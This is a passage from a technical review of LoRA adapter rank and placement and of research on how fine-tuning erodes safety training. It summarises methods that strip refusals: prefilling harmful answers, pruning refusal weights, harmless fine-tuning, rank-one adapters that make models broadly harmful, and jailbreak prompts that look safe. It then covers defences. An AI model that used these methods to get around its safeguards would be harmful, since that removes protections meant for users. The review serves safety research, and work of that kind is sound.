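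Biderman and colleagues had found the same pattern on programming exercises. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a related result for adapters trained on records of AI agents performing tasks. In a model with 9 billion weights, adapters in the attention blocks alone cut one type of failure on new tasks from 28% to 16%, and adapters in both the attention and MLP blocks cut it to 5%.

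Nobody ran a circuit analysis on these tasks beforehand, and published circuits would have supported conflicting choices of which weights to train. In entity tracking and the indirect-object task, researchers described the mechanism mainly in terms of attention heads, and Chen and colleagues found that attention circuits change more than MLP circuits during training. Either result might suggest training the attention matrices. Research on factual recall favours the MLP blocks instead. But MLP adapters also had an advantage in instruction training and mathematics, where there is little reason to think that stored facts explain it.

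Thinking Machines offers an explanation that doesn't involve circuits. In a short training run, learning from token i affects the prediction of token j to the extent that their gradients point the same way:

K(i, j) = g_i · g_j

This product is a sum over all the weights, so the matrices with the most weights usually contribute most. Since most of a layer's weights are in its MLP matrices, an adapter that leaves them out omits most of the sum and learns differently from full fine-tuning. The number of weights is only a rough guide, because one matrix can dominate the gradient. Zhang and colleagues found such a matrix using PAGE scores, and it was also in an MLP block.

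### Training at different depths

General knowledge of what layers do can partly predict where an adapter will work. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained adapters in an early, middle or late quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's layers, or in all 32. They predicted in advance which depth would suit each of five learning goals, based on earlier studies suggesting that early layers process words, middle layers relations and late layers output.

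Ramnauth and Scassellati invented 25 items for each goal. For example, the model had to learn that "daxel" means bird, that a fictional country has a certain capital, or that it should ask for a recipient when a user requests an email without naming one. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new uses of what the model had learned, which they call transfer.

| Learning goal | Early | Middle | Late | All layers |
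|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word for a known thing | 40.6 | 50.7 | 55.0 | 84.9 |
| Invented fact | 20.4 | 35.3 | 63.1 | 82.0 |
| When to ask for missing details | 88.2 | 90.4 | 87.6 | 94.2 |
| Invented cause and effect | 55.1 | 68.0 | 58.7 | 80.2 |
| Whether a procedure is complete | 33.8 | 62.4 | 58.7 | 68.7 |

The experiments also measured how well the model learned the items themselves and whether it avoided using the new knowledge where it did not apply. Early layers learned new words almost as well as the whole model (97.2% against 99.7%), even though the words transferred poorly. For missing details, late layers were best at choosing the right question, while middle layers were better at recognizing when no question was needed.

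Ramnauth and Scassellati tested one main prediction for each goal in five models, and 23 of the 25 comparisons came out in the expected direction, though a few by under three points. In one of the two failures, Qwen2.5 14B learned new words 47.7 points better in late layers than in early ones.

This is a modest success for mechanistic knowledge, because the predictions only compare adapters restricted to different quarters of the model. They don't identify a quarter where adapters work as well as they do across the whole model. A control compared rank-2 adapters in all layers with rank-8 adapters in the best quarter, which have equal capacity. For four of the five goals, the rank-2 adapters did at least as well on transfer. On invented facts they scored 86.0%, against 65.1% for the late layers.

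The results also varied between runs. The rank-8 adapters in that control nominally repeat the main experiment, yet early-layer transfer for new words was 40.6% in the main experiment and 64.2% in the control. Differences of a few points between depths are therefore not reliable. The choice of model explained more of the variation in the results (34%) than the learning goal did (25%).

More specific knowledge of a mechanism could have misled an engineer here. Causal tracing usually locates factual recall in the early and middle layers, where editing methods such as ROME also work, but ordinary training on new facts worked best in late layers. In another case, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) studied an arithmetic task about months and located the addition in layer 18 of a 32-layer model. However, training an adapter in a single MLP block did not help when the block was past about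 layer 14, at any rank from 1 to 16. An adapter in layer 3 reached 71.9%. Apparently, training could improve the input to the addition but could not achieve the same by changing the layer that performed it.

*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) used path patching to measure what each layer contributes to an adaptation. Early layers mattered on all its tasks, while the contributions of middle and late layers varied by task. A circuit from one task is thus unlikely to give a good placement of low-rank updates for other tasks.

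### Following a procedure

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* that adapters fail when a model must follow a branching procedure through a long conversation. They drew flowcharts for booking travel, supporting Zoom users, and handling insurance claims. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write conversations that followed paths through the flowcharts, then trained models on the conversations but not the flowcharts.

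Dennis and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on 1,912 travel-booking conversations, using either full fine-tuning or adapters on every attention and MLP matrix. Each trained model then talked to a simulated customer in 200 scenarios. Two language models rated how correctly the trained model had carried out the procedure, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Judge | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
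|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.50 | 2.54 | 2.44 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.69 | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.10 | 4.32 |

The adapters ended at least 95% of conversations, but often skipped steps or stopped too early. On insurance claims, which have the largest flowchart, Qwen3 8B scored 1.90 at rank 32, 2.10 at rank 128 and 4.47 with full fine-tuning. On Zoom support, the scores were closer, at 3.99, 4.14 and 4.50.

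To explain the failure, Dennis and colleagues examined the full update for travel booking. Its mean effective rank, which estimates how many directions an update uses substantially, was 888. The best rank-128 approximation would capture 42.5% of the update's energy on average, and only 27% to 30% in the MLP matrices. They conclude that LoRA's rank is too low to represent the update, so changing the optimizer or learning rate could not fix the failure.

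The calculation shows only that a rank-128 adapter cannot copy this particular update. Another update might teach the same procedure, and some of the energy in this one may be unrelated to the procedure. The 128 largest singular components held 33% of the energy in the updates to the query matrices, compared with about 21% in a random-noise matrix of the same size (2,048 by 2,048).

A lack of rank also doesn't easily explain why scores fell at higher ranks. Dennis and colleagues used one learning rate for all the adapters and set α to twice the rank, which holds the scale α/r at 2. According to Thinking Machines' analysis, the expected first change to the weights is then proportional to the rank, so it was eight times as large for the rank-128 adapter as for the rank-16 one. Biderman and colleagues recommend the same α, but with a search for the learning rate.

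Overfitting is another possibility. At rank 32, the loss on held-out conversations was lowest after three epochs and then rose, but training continued for 20. Dennis and colleagues selected the best checkpoint from full fine-tuning, but don't say whether they did the same for LoRA.

The adapter reached a lower minimum loss, 0.81 at rank 32 against 0.89 for full fine-tuning. Dennis and colleagues take this as evidence that LoRA learned the wording of the conversations without learning the procedure. The result also suggests caution about Thinking Machines' method, since two models with similar loss may behave very differently over a whole conversation. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* measured task scores and found a smaller gap. Adapters of rank 16, 32 and 64 all improved its agents, and full fine-tuning on a larger set of records scored about 0.04 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

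### Reproducing the effect instead of the weights

Reproducing an update's effect can require a lower rank than reproducing the update itself. In *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, Conangla Planes (2026) considers a single attention head with a known full-rank update Δ to its query matrix, and works out how closely an update of rank r can match the resulting attention probabilities on a given task's inputs.

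The singular values of Δ are not enough to determine whether a low-rank update will work for a task. Suppose Δ is a 2 by 2 diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1. Its best rank-one approximation keeps only the 10, which accounts for 99% of the energy. But if every input in the task has zero as its first entry, this approximation has no effect, while a rank-one update that keeps only the 1 matches the full update exactly.

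Conangla Planes therefore weights the update by what the task uses. Let Σ describe which inputs reach the query matrix, and let G describe which changes to a query alter the attention scores, given the task's keys. The error that remains at rank r depends on

T_r = the sum of the squared singular values of G^½ Δ Σ^½, leaving out the r largest

Under certain assumptions, the smallest error that any rank-r update can achieve then satisfies

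c · min(T_r, √T_r) ≤ smallest error ≤ min(T_r/4, √(2T_r))

The error is the average KL divergence between the two sets of attention probabilities, and c is a constant that depends on the task. Directions that the task never uses don't contribute to T_r. Attention can reduce the required rank further, because when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, even a large change in the scores may barely affect the probabilities. Conangla Planes constructs cases where matching the scores exactly requires rank 9, but rank 6 is enough to match the limiting attention arbitrarily closely.

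This undermines the inference from "rank 128 holds 42.5% of the energy" to "rank 128 is too low", but it doesn't show that rank 128 is enough. The theorem covers attention, and the shortfall in Dennis and colleagues' updates was largest in the MLP matrices. In one of Conangla Planes's examples, the upper and lower limits can also differ by a factor of 20,000. The bigger obstacle to prediction is that an engineer has Δ only after training a full-rank update. Before then, the engineer could measure Σ and G on the original model but would still have to guess Δ.

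Reinforcement learning shows the same difference in practice. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates had nearly full rank, although rounding may have inflated the measured rank. Thinking Machines nevertheless matched full fine-tuning with rank-1 updates.

### When one direction is enough

A rank-one adapter computes a single number from its input and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. This can change a model's behaviour widely. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a single rank-one adapter on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can be enough to make a model harmful in general.

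In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained nine rank-one adapters in Qwen2.5 14B. They extracted a direction associated with the harmful behaviour from one misaligned model's activations. Removing this direction also suppressed the behaviour in models trained on other data with higher-rank adapters. Those adapters could use more directions, but the models' misbehaviour depended heavily on this shared one.

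Some ordinary tasks need an even smaller update. The "shift adapter" in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) adds one trained vector per layer, the same for every input and token. Across 18 models and a range of tasks, such as multiple-choice questions and sorting news articles, it averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. Both methods used learning rates selected for them. A constant vector cannot store much about individual questions, so most of the gain probably came from abilities the models already had.

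These results suggest how mechanistic knowledge could predict the necessary rank. If an analyst finds that a model already represents a behaviour along one direction, a rank-one adapter has a good chance of strengthening that behaviour. But Soligo and colleagues found their direction after fine-tuning, so they did not test this kind of prediction.

### Unused rank

Adapters often fail to use the rank they have. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping, in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, report that the rank an engineer sets is an unreliable guide to the number of directions that training uses. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measure this number by the effective rank

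effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of them all. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the sum and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Sawada and Goyal trained adapters in the MLP down matrices of Qwen2.5 0.5B on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa. At rank 896, the highest these matrices allow, their effective rank was only 361. The adapters used a smaller share of their rank as that rank rose, and the share was usually lowest in the late layers.

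An adapter might leave directions unused because the task doesn't need them. To test whether the unused directions could help, Sawada and Goyal added a loss term that rewards more even use of directions. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

| Method | Training mixture | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 896 | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| LoRA, rank 896, with the added term | 4.53 | 14.65 |
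| Full training of the same matrices | 5.64 | 16.56 |

With the added term, the adapter learned the mixture better and forgot less about ordinary text, so at least some of the unused directions were useful. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) had linked forgetting to the large new singular directions that LoRA adds, which are nearly perpendicular to the pretrained ones. In Sawada and Goyal's experiments, such directions made up 96% of the standard update and 97% of the one that forgot less, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference in forgetting.

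The last row of the table comes from a single run with an adapter of rank 896, which can express any update to these matrices. Its results must therefore differ from those of full fine-tuning because of how the two methods learn, not because the adapter lacks capacity. *LoFT* (Tastan et al.) narrowed the usual gap between the methods by changing only how the adapter learns, making Adam's running averages for it imitate those of full fine-tuning. When an adapter falls short, an engineer therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether it needed more rank or better training.

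## How shallow is safety training, and can its weights be singled out?

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data, such as general instructions or school mathematics, can make it answer harmful requests that it used to decline. If safety training had changed a small, identifiable set of weights, an engineer could prevent this by freezing them. Researchers often describe safety training as shallow, which suggests that those weights should be easy to find, but the description can mean four things:

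- **Confined to the first tokens.** Safety training changes how an answer begins but not how it continues. The main evidence comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.
- **Small in weight change.** Safety training moves the weights only slightly. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*
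- **Carried by few weights or directions.** A model stops refusing if it loses a small part of its weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, reported this for Llama 2.
- **Laid over abilities that remain.** Training changes what a model does with an ability but leaves the ability in place, as in the counting models of Jain, Kirk and colleagues. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that a model can likewise go on recognizing harm after fine-tuning has stopped it from refusing.

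Safety training can be shallow in that it mainly changes the first few words of a response, without being confined to a small set of weights. For example, a model could learn to open with "I cannot" through tiny changes to all of its weights.

### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues gave models 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for the base version of Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had already learned in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training only had to make the opening likely.

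Qi and colleagues then compared the safety-trained models with their base versions at each token of a harmful answer. The output probabilities differed far more at the first few tokens than later. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Suppose safety training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.4 to 0.0008, but a model that has begun the answer still has a 0.8 probability of finishing it. Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers in 42.1% of cases when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, and in 57.0% when the first 40 were supplied.

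To teach the model to recover later in a harmful answer, they trained it further on 256 examples, half the time placing the refusal after up to 100 tokens of such an answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. The two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, with little loss of general quality. The model also kept more of its safety when they later fine-tuned it on harmless data, though fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo much of it.

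Fine-tuning itself acts most strongly on the opening tokens, because the safety-trained model gives compliant openings a low probability and the gradient there is large. Qi and colleagues therefore multiplied each token's gradient by

2σ(β · [log p_original − log p_now])

where σ is the logistic function and p is the probability of the training token, in the original model and in the model being trained. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it originally was. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's log-probability has risen by 1, the factor is 0.24 with β = 2 and 0.95 with β = 0.1. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, which was 1.5% before fine-tuning.

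| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary training | Early tokens constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The constraint lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 4.3 points and scores on the other two harmless tasks by less than two points. Fine-tuning could still change any weight. Qi and colleagues protected refusals by limiting changes in the model's output, without knowing which weights produce refusals.

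How far into an answer safety training reaches depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression score across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0. A model may also recognize harm late in an answer even if safety training mainly affects the first few tokens it outputs. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the longer the answer had run.

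### Few weights, and the attempt to freeze them

Wei and colleagues found a set of weights in the Llama 2 chat models, less than 3% of the total, that matter for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. When they described each matrix by directions instead of individual weights, fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions were enough. Removing either set raised the share of harmful prompts the model failed to refuse from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

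Guessing would give about 37.5% on those tests, so a model at 50% has lost about two fifths of its advantage over chance. One of the low-rank removals separated refusal from general ability more cleanly, leaving accuracy at 58% while 71% of harmful prompts went unrefused. But when Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, including those that ordinary tasks also use, accuracy fell to about 35%. Refusing evidently relies on many of the same weights as answering, and the sparse set excludes those shared weights.

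They then froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the model no longer refused.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

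Freezing weights helped against fine-tuning on ten examples. With 100 examples, it made almost no difference until two thirds of the weights were frozen, and even then the effect was small. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the old mechanism, much as the two-weight model could reach its target with either weight frozen.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues compared supervised safety training, DPO and unlearning on artificial tasks in which the same instruction is safe for some objects and unsafe for others. All three methods made small changes to MLP weights that moved unsafe inputs towards directions the weight matrix barely responds to. Safe and unsafe inputs then formed separate clusters. Prompts designed to evade the safeguards produced activations closer to those of safe inputs, so the model treated them as safe. The researchers confirmed parts of this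 account in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

A small change can thus have a wide effect, as the rank-one adapters that made models broadly harmful also showed.

### A test for safety subspaces

Several defences assume that safety training and its undoing take place in a subspace, meaning a limited set of directions in each weight matrix. If so, blocking updates there would preserve refusals and let the model learn everything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights.

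They built two candidate subspaces for each matrix. One came from the difference between the released chat model and its base model, and the other from the change produced by training the base model only on safe answers. If the columns of U_k are the k leading directions in the singular value decomposition of either difference, any later update splits into a part inside the candidate subspace and a part outside it:

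ΔW = U_k U_kᵀ ΔW + (I − U_k U_kᵀ) ΔW

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained models on mathematics, harmful answers, and a mixture with 20% harmful data, then added back only one part of each update. As controls, they used k directions drawn at random from the same decomposition and k directions from the decomposition of a random matrix.

The share of energy in the subspace grew in proportion to k for both the harmful and the mathematical update, and the random subspaces held just as much. A real safety subspace should have held more of the harmful update's energy than of the mathematical one's. The leading directions had a larger effect than random ones on both kinds of learning, making the harmful update more harmful and the mathematical update more useful. The researchers conclude that the model's behaviour is generally sensitive to these directions.

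The table gives the paper's results for the mixed data with half of the directions kept. The paper's accompanying text describes removing the directions, but its caption and numbers fit keeping them. A language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the update kept | 3B: GSM8K, % | 3B: harm | 7B: GSM8K, % | 7B: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 1.47 | 74 | 1.30 |
| Leading directions | 65 | 1.69 | 75 | 1.60 |
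| Random choice of the same directions | 64 | 1.62 | 76 | 1.46 |
| Directions from a random matrix | 64 | 1.57 | 75 | 1.48 |
| All | 73 | 1.99 | 81 | 1.96 |

Harm and usefulness rise together, as Ponkshe and colleagues say, though not in strict proportion. In the 7B model, the leading directions brought back more of the harm than random directions did, but no more of the mathematical ability. The gaps are small for a five-point scale, but they leave open the possibility that harm and usefulness can be partly separated.

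A direct comparison of the updates gave stronger evidence against a separate subspace. In the released chat models, the main directions of the harmful update overlapped more with those of the mathematical update than with those of safety training. In the models trained only on safe answers, the safety and mathematical updates overlapped most. Activations showed no clear division either, since those from two sets of harmful prompts were not always more similar to each other than to those from mathematics prompts.

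These tests measure safety in the largest components of an update, so they could miss a small subspace with little energy. Wei and colleagues found their sparse set only after subtracting what ordinary tasks use, a step Ponkshe and colleagues did not include. Both results can be true, because refusing may depend on a few separable directions even though safety training as a whole has no subspace of its own.

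### How a harmless update can curve towards safety

Harmless fine-tuning should leave safety intact, according to one geometric argument. If refusals are sensitive to only d of the n directions in a model's weight space, then on average a fraction d/n of a random update's squared length lies in those directions. For 1,000 directions out of a billion, that is one millionth. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that an update can start out perpendicular to the sensitive directions but not stay that way.

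They measure damage as the fall in the log-probability of safe answers. Near the starting weights this is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the weight change and F is the Fisher information matrix, the same measure of sensitivity that appeared in the argument about RLVR. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

Δ ≈ −t·g + ½t²·Hg

Here g is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start of fine-tuning, and H is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. Even if the first term avoids the sensitive directions entirely, the second can still point partly along them, because the gradient changes direction as the weights move.

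An invented example with two weights shows the effect. Weight a is used for the task and weight s for safety, and both start at 0. The task loss is −a − a·s, and the damage to safety is 50s². The gradient for s is −a, which is zero at first, so the first step changes only a. But after time t, a has grown to about t and pushes s upwards, so s is about t²/2 and the damage is about 12.5t⁴. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16, for example from 0.00125 at t = 0.1 to 0.02 at t = 0.2.

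This is the fourth-power law. Let γ be the strength with which Hg points into the sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity, and let ε bound the initial overlap. Combining Springer and colleagues' two main theorems gives, apart from higher-order terms,

damage ≥ ½(½γt² − εt)²

once t exceeds 2ε/γ. Before then, the small initial overlap can dominate.

The law depends on strong assumptions. The simplest version requires the original model to match the ideal safe behaviour exactly, though Springer and colleagues also give weaker conditions. They model training as a continuous flow along the gradient, whereas engineers normally use finite steps and an optimizer such as Adam. The result covers only the early part of training. Above all, the coupling γ must be greater than zero, and they could not measure it because the calculation takes too much computation. They describe the loss of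 safety as inevitable, but their proof shows this only where the coupling exists.

Their experiments test other parts of the theory. They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the weight update written as one long vector. In full fine-tuning, harmful data and bad medical or financial advice mostly had higher scores than harmless data. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Computing the score also requires the finished update, so an engineer could do it before testing the model's safety but not before training.

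Not every fine-tuning run weakened safety. Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 on a five-point scale before LoRA training on GSM8K or dialogue summaries, and 1.10 afterward.

### Damage in the last layers

Guo, Chen and colleagues locate the failure in a particular part of the network. They gave copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B extra safety training until they gave no harmful answers on the test. Full fine-tuning on only 100 harmless instructions then raised the rate of harmful answers in the Llama copies to 60% and 86%.

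To find where this happened, the researchers computed each matrix's sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of its Fisher matrix, using gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. Sharpness measures how strongly refusals respond to a change in the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning, sharpness fell in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP down matrix. For science questions, sharpness in that matrix rose only 1.2-fold. The researchers infer that late MLP blocks turn the recognition of harm into a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this process.

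Sharpness does not show which weights moved, and it may have risen partly because refusals became less likely. For a single token with probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to the token's score is 1 − p. This is 0.01 when a refusal token has probability 0.99 and 0.9 when it has probability 0.1, so the gradients grow as refusals become unlikely, whatever caused the change. Accuracy on the science questions fell much less, so a smaller rise in sharpness there is unsurprising. The concentration of the increase in late layers is more informative than its size. If sharpness can change this much in so short a run, changes in F may not be the minor correction that Springer and colleagues take them to be.

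Guo, Chen and colleagues also patched activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Replacing the residual stream after the last layer restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusal tokens outscored compliant ones. This was to be expected, since that vector contains everything the model has computed for the next token. Patches in earlier layers restored less, which is better evidence because it means the fine-tuned model's later layers still altered the result.

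The evidence that recognition of harm survives fine-tuning is stronger. When the researchers decoded the likely tokens at each layer, the refusal signal still rose in the fine-tuned model, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The researchers did not test a model that had never had safety training, so it is unclear how much the earlier training contributed to this quick recovery.

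They also restored many refusals by starting the answer with an apology. This is weaker evidence, because Qi and colleagues got the same effect in base models.

The damage was less selective than the argument implies, at least in Llama. The released model's rate of harmful answers rose from 6% to 75%, but its MMLU score also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. The damage was more selective in Qwen, where harmful answers rose from 7% to 64% and MMLU fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

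### Defences that freeze or project

Newer defences have done better than Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment. GuardSpace, the method in Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, first records the inputs X that each weight matrix receives on harmful prompts. It freezes the components of the matrix that respond most to them and trains a low-rank adapter made from the rest. It also multiplies the adapter by a projector P chosen so that PX = 0. The adapter's contribution on the recorded prompts is then

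BAPX = 0

whatever values A and B take. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama 2 7B Chat had a harmful score of 3.6% with GuardSpace and 14.4% with AsFT, an earlier defence that penalizes updates in harmful directions. GuardSpace's accuracy on the task was also slightly higher, at 28.0% against 26.0%.

The guarantee covers only inputs that lie in the recorded directions, so new kinds of harmful request could fall outside it. It also protects the model's response to those inputs, not a particular set of weights.

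*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) argues that freezing weights fails because individual weights are the wrong coordinates to freeze. If a refusal depends on the sum of two weights, w1 + w2, freezing w1 doesn't protect it, because changing w2 still changes the sum. If training instead uses the sum and difference of the two weights as its parameters, freezing the sum fully protects the refusal and leaves the difference free to change.

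The WSR-Tune method finds the main directions U of the activations on safety data, rewrites each weight matrix W as WU, and freezes the 10% of the entries of WU with the largest safety gradients. One test measured how often four kinds of harmful prompt succeeded against a safety-trained Llama 2 7B after it was fine-tuned.

| Entries frozen | Successful harmful prompts, % |
|---|---|
| None | 53.8 |
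| 10%, original coordinates | 34.0 |
| 30%, original coordinates | 21.4 |
| 50%, original coordinates | 18.4 |
| 10%, new coordinates | 14.7 |

The change of coordinates clearly helped here, but it mattered less in a separate ablation on Llama 2 7B Chat. The success rate there was 20.8% with full fine-tuning, 9.2% with freezing in the original coordinates and 6.9% with WSR-Tune. Freezing in the original coordinates therefore achieved over four fifths of WSR-Tune's reduction, and its GSM8K accuracy was 1.4 points higher.

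This is a much better result than Wei and colleagues got from freezing weights. The difference may be due to the training data, since they fine-tuned on general instructions, a kind of training that rewards compliance with almost any request, while Kim and colleagues' ablation used mathematics. The ablation did not include freezing a random 10% of the weights, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right ones.

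Choosing weights by location can also leave a model less safe than full fine-tuning does. Kim and colleagues compared WSR-Tune with eight other defences, including SN-Tune, which freezes neurons it identifies as critical to safety. After fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, harmful prompts succeeded 54.4% of the time with SN-Tune, 9.3% with full fine-tuning and 5.6% with WSR-Tune.

A localized defence should also beat ordinary LoRA, which can preserve much of a model's safety without locating the weights responsible for it. In Guo, Chen and colleagues' tests, after the released Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 100 harmless instructions, 2.4% of its answers were harmful with LoRA and 75.4% with full fine-tuning. After 5,000 instructions, the rates were 44.8% and 71.2%, so LoRA protected the model less with more data.

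### Safety scores and working models

The defences are hard to compare because safety scores depend heavily on the test. In GuardSpace's evaluation, AsFT had a harmful score of 14.4% and a GSM8K accuracy of 26.0%. Kim and colleagues ran it on the same model and task and measured a harmful score of 5.3% and an accuracy of 19.7%. A method can also look safe because it barely learned the new task. In Kim and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning reached 41.2% on GSM8K, more than twice AsFT's accuracy.

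Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should choose training settings by task performance, as a practitioner would, and then measure safety. They trained LoRA adapters for four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets. On the datasets with checkable answers, safety usually worsened in the first two epochs and then improved. By the last epoch, when task accuracy was generally highest, the two 8B models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen3 4B was safer. Only Llama 3.2 1B was less safe on average. Fine-tuning on harmless data therefore does not always make a model less safe, and researchers' conclusions can depend on when they stop training.

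They also found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that an automatic judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. Some of the measured loss of safety was therefore a loss of the ability to give a sensible answer. Wei and colleagues' measure has a similar weakness, because it counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a failure to refuse.

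Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They fine-tuned Granite Guardian, a model that screens requests for other AI systems, on harmless instructions. Its refusal rate on 20 harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, but every output was ambiguous rather than compliant. A penalty on changes to the activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts brought refusals back to 75%. The result looks more like a general breakdown than the removal of a separate safety mechanism.

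### What the safety training teaches

Most of these defences take the original safety training as given and try to preserve it, but the choice of training data can also affect how widely good behaviour carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older versions of Claude on different kinds of data. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

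Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A model can therefore do well on a safety test after learning something narrow, while less direct training generalises more broadly. These experiments compared behaviour, not weights, so they don't show whether the less direct training changed more of the model or changed the same parts differently.
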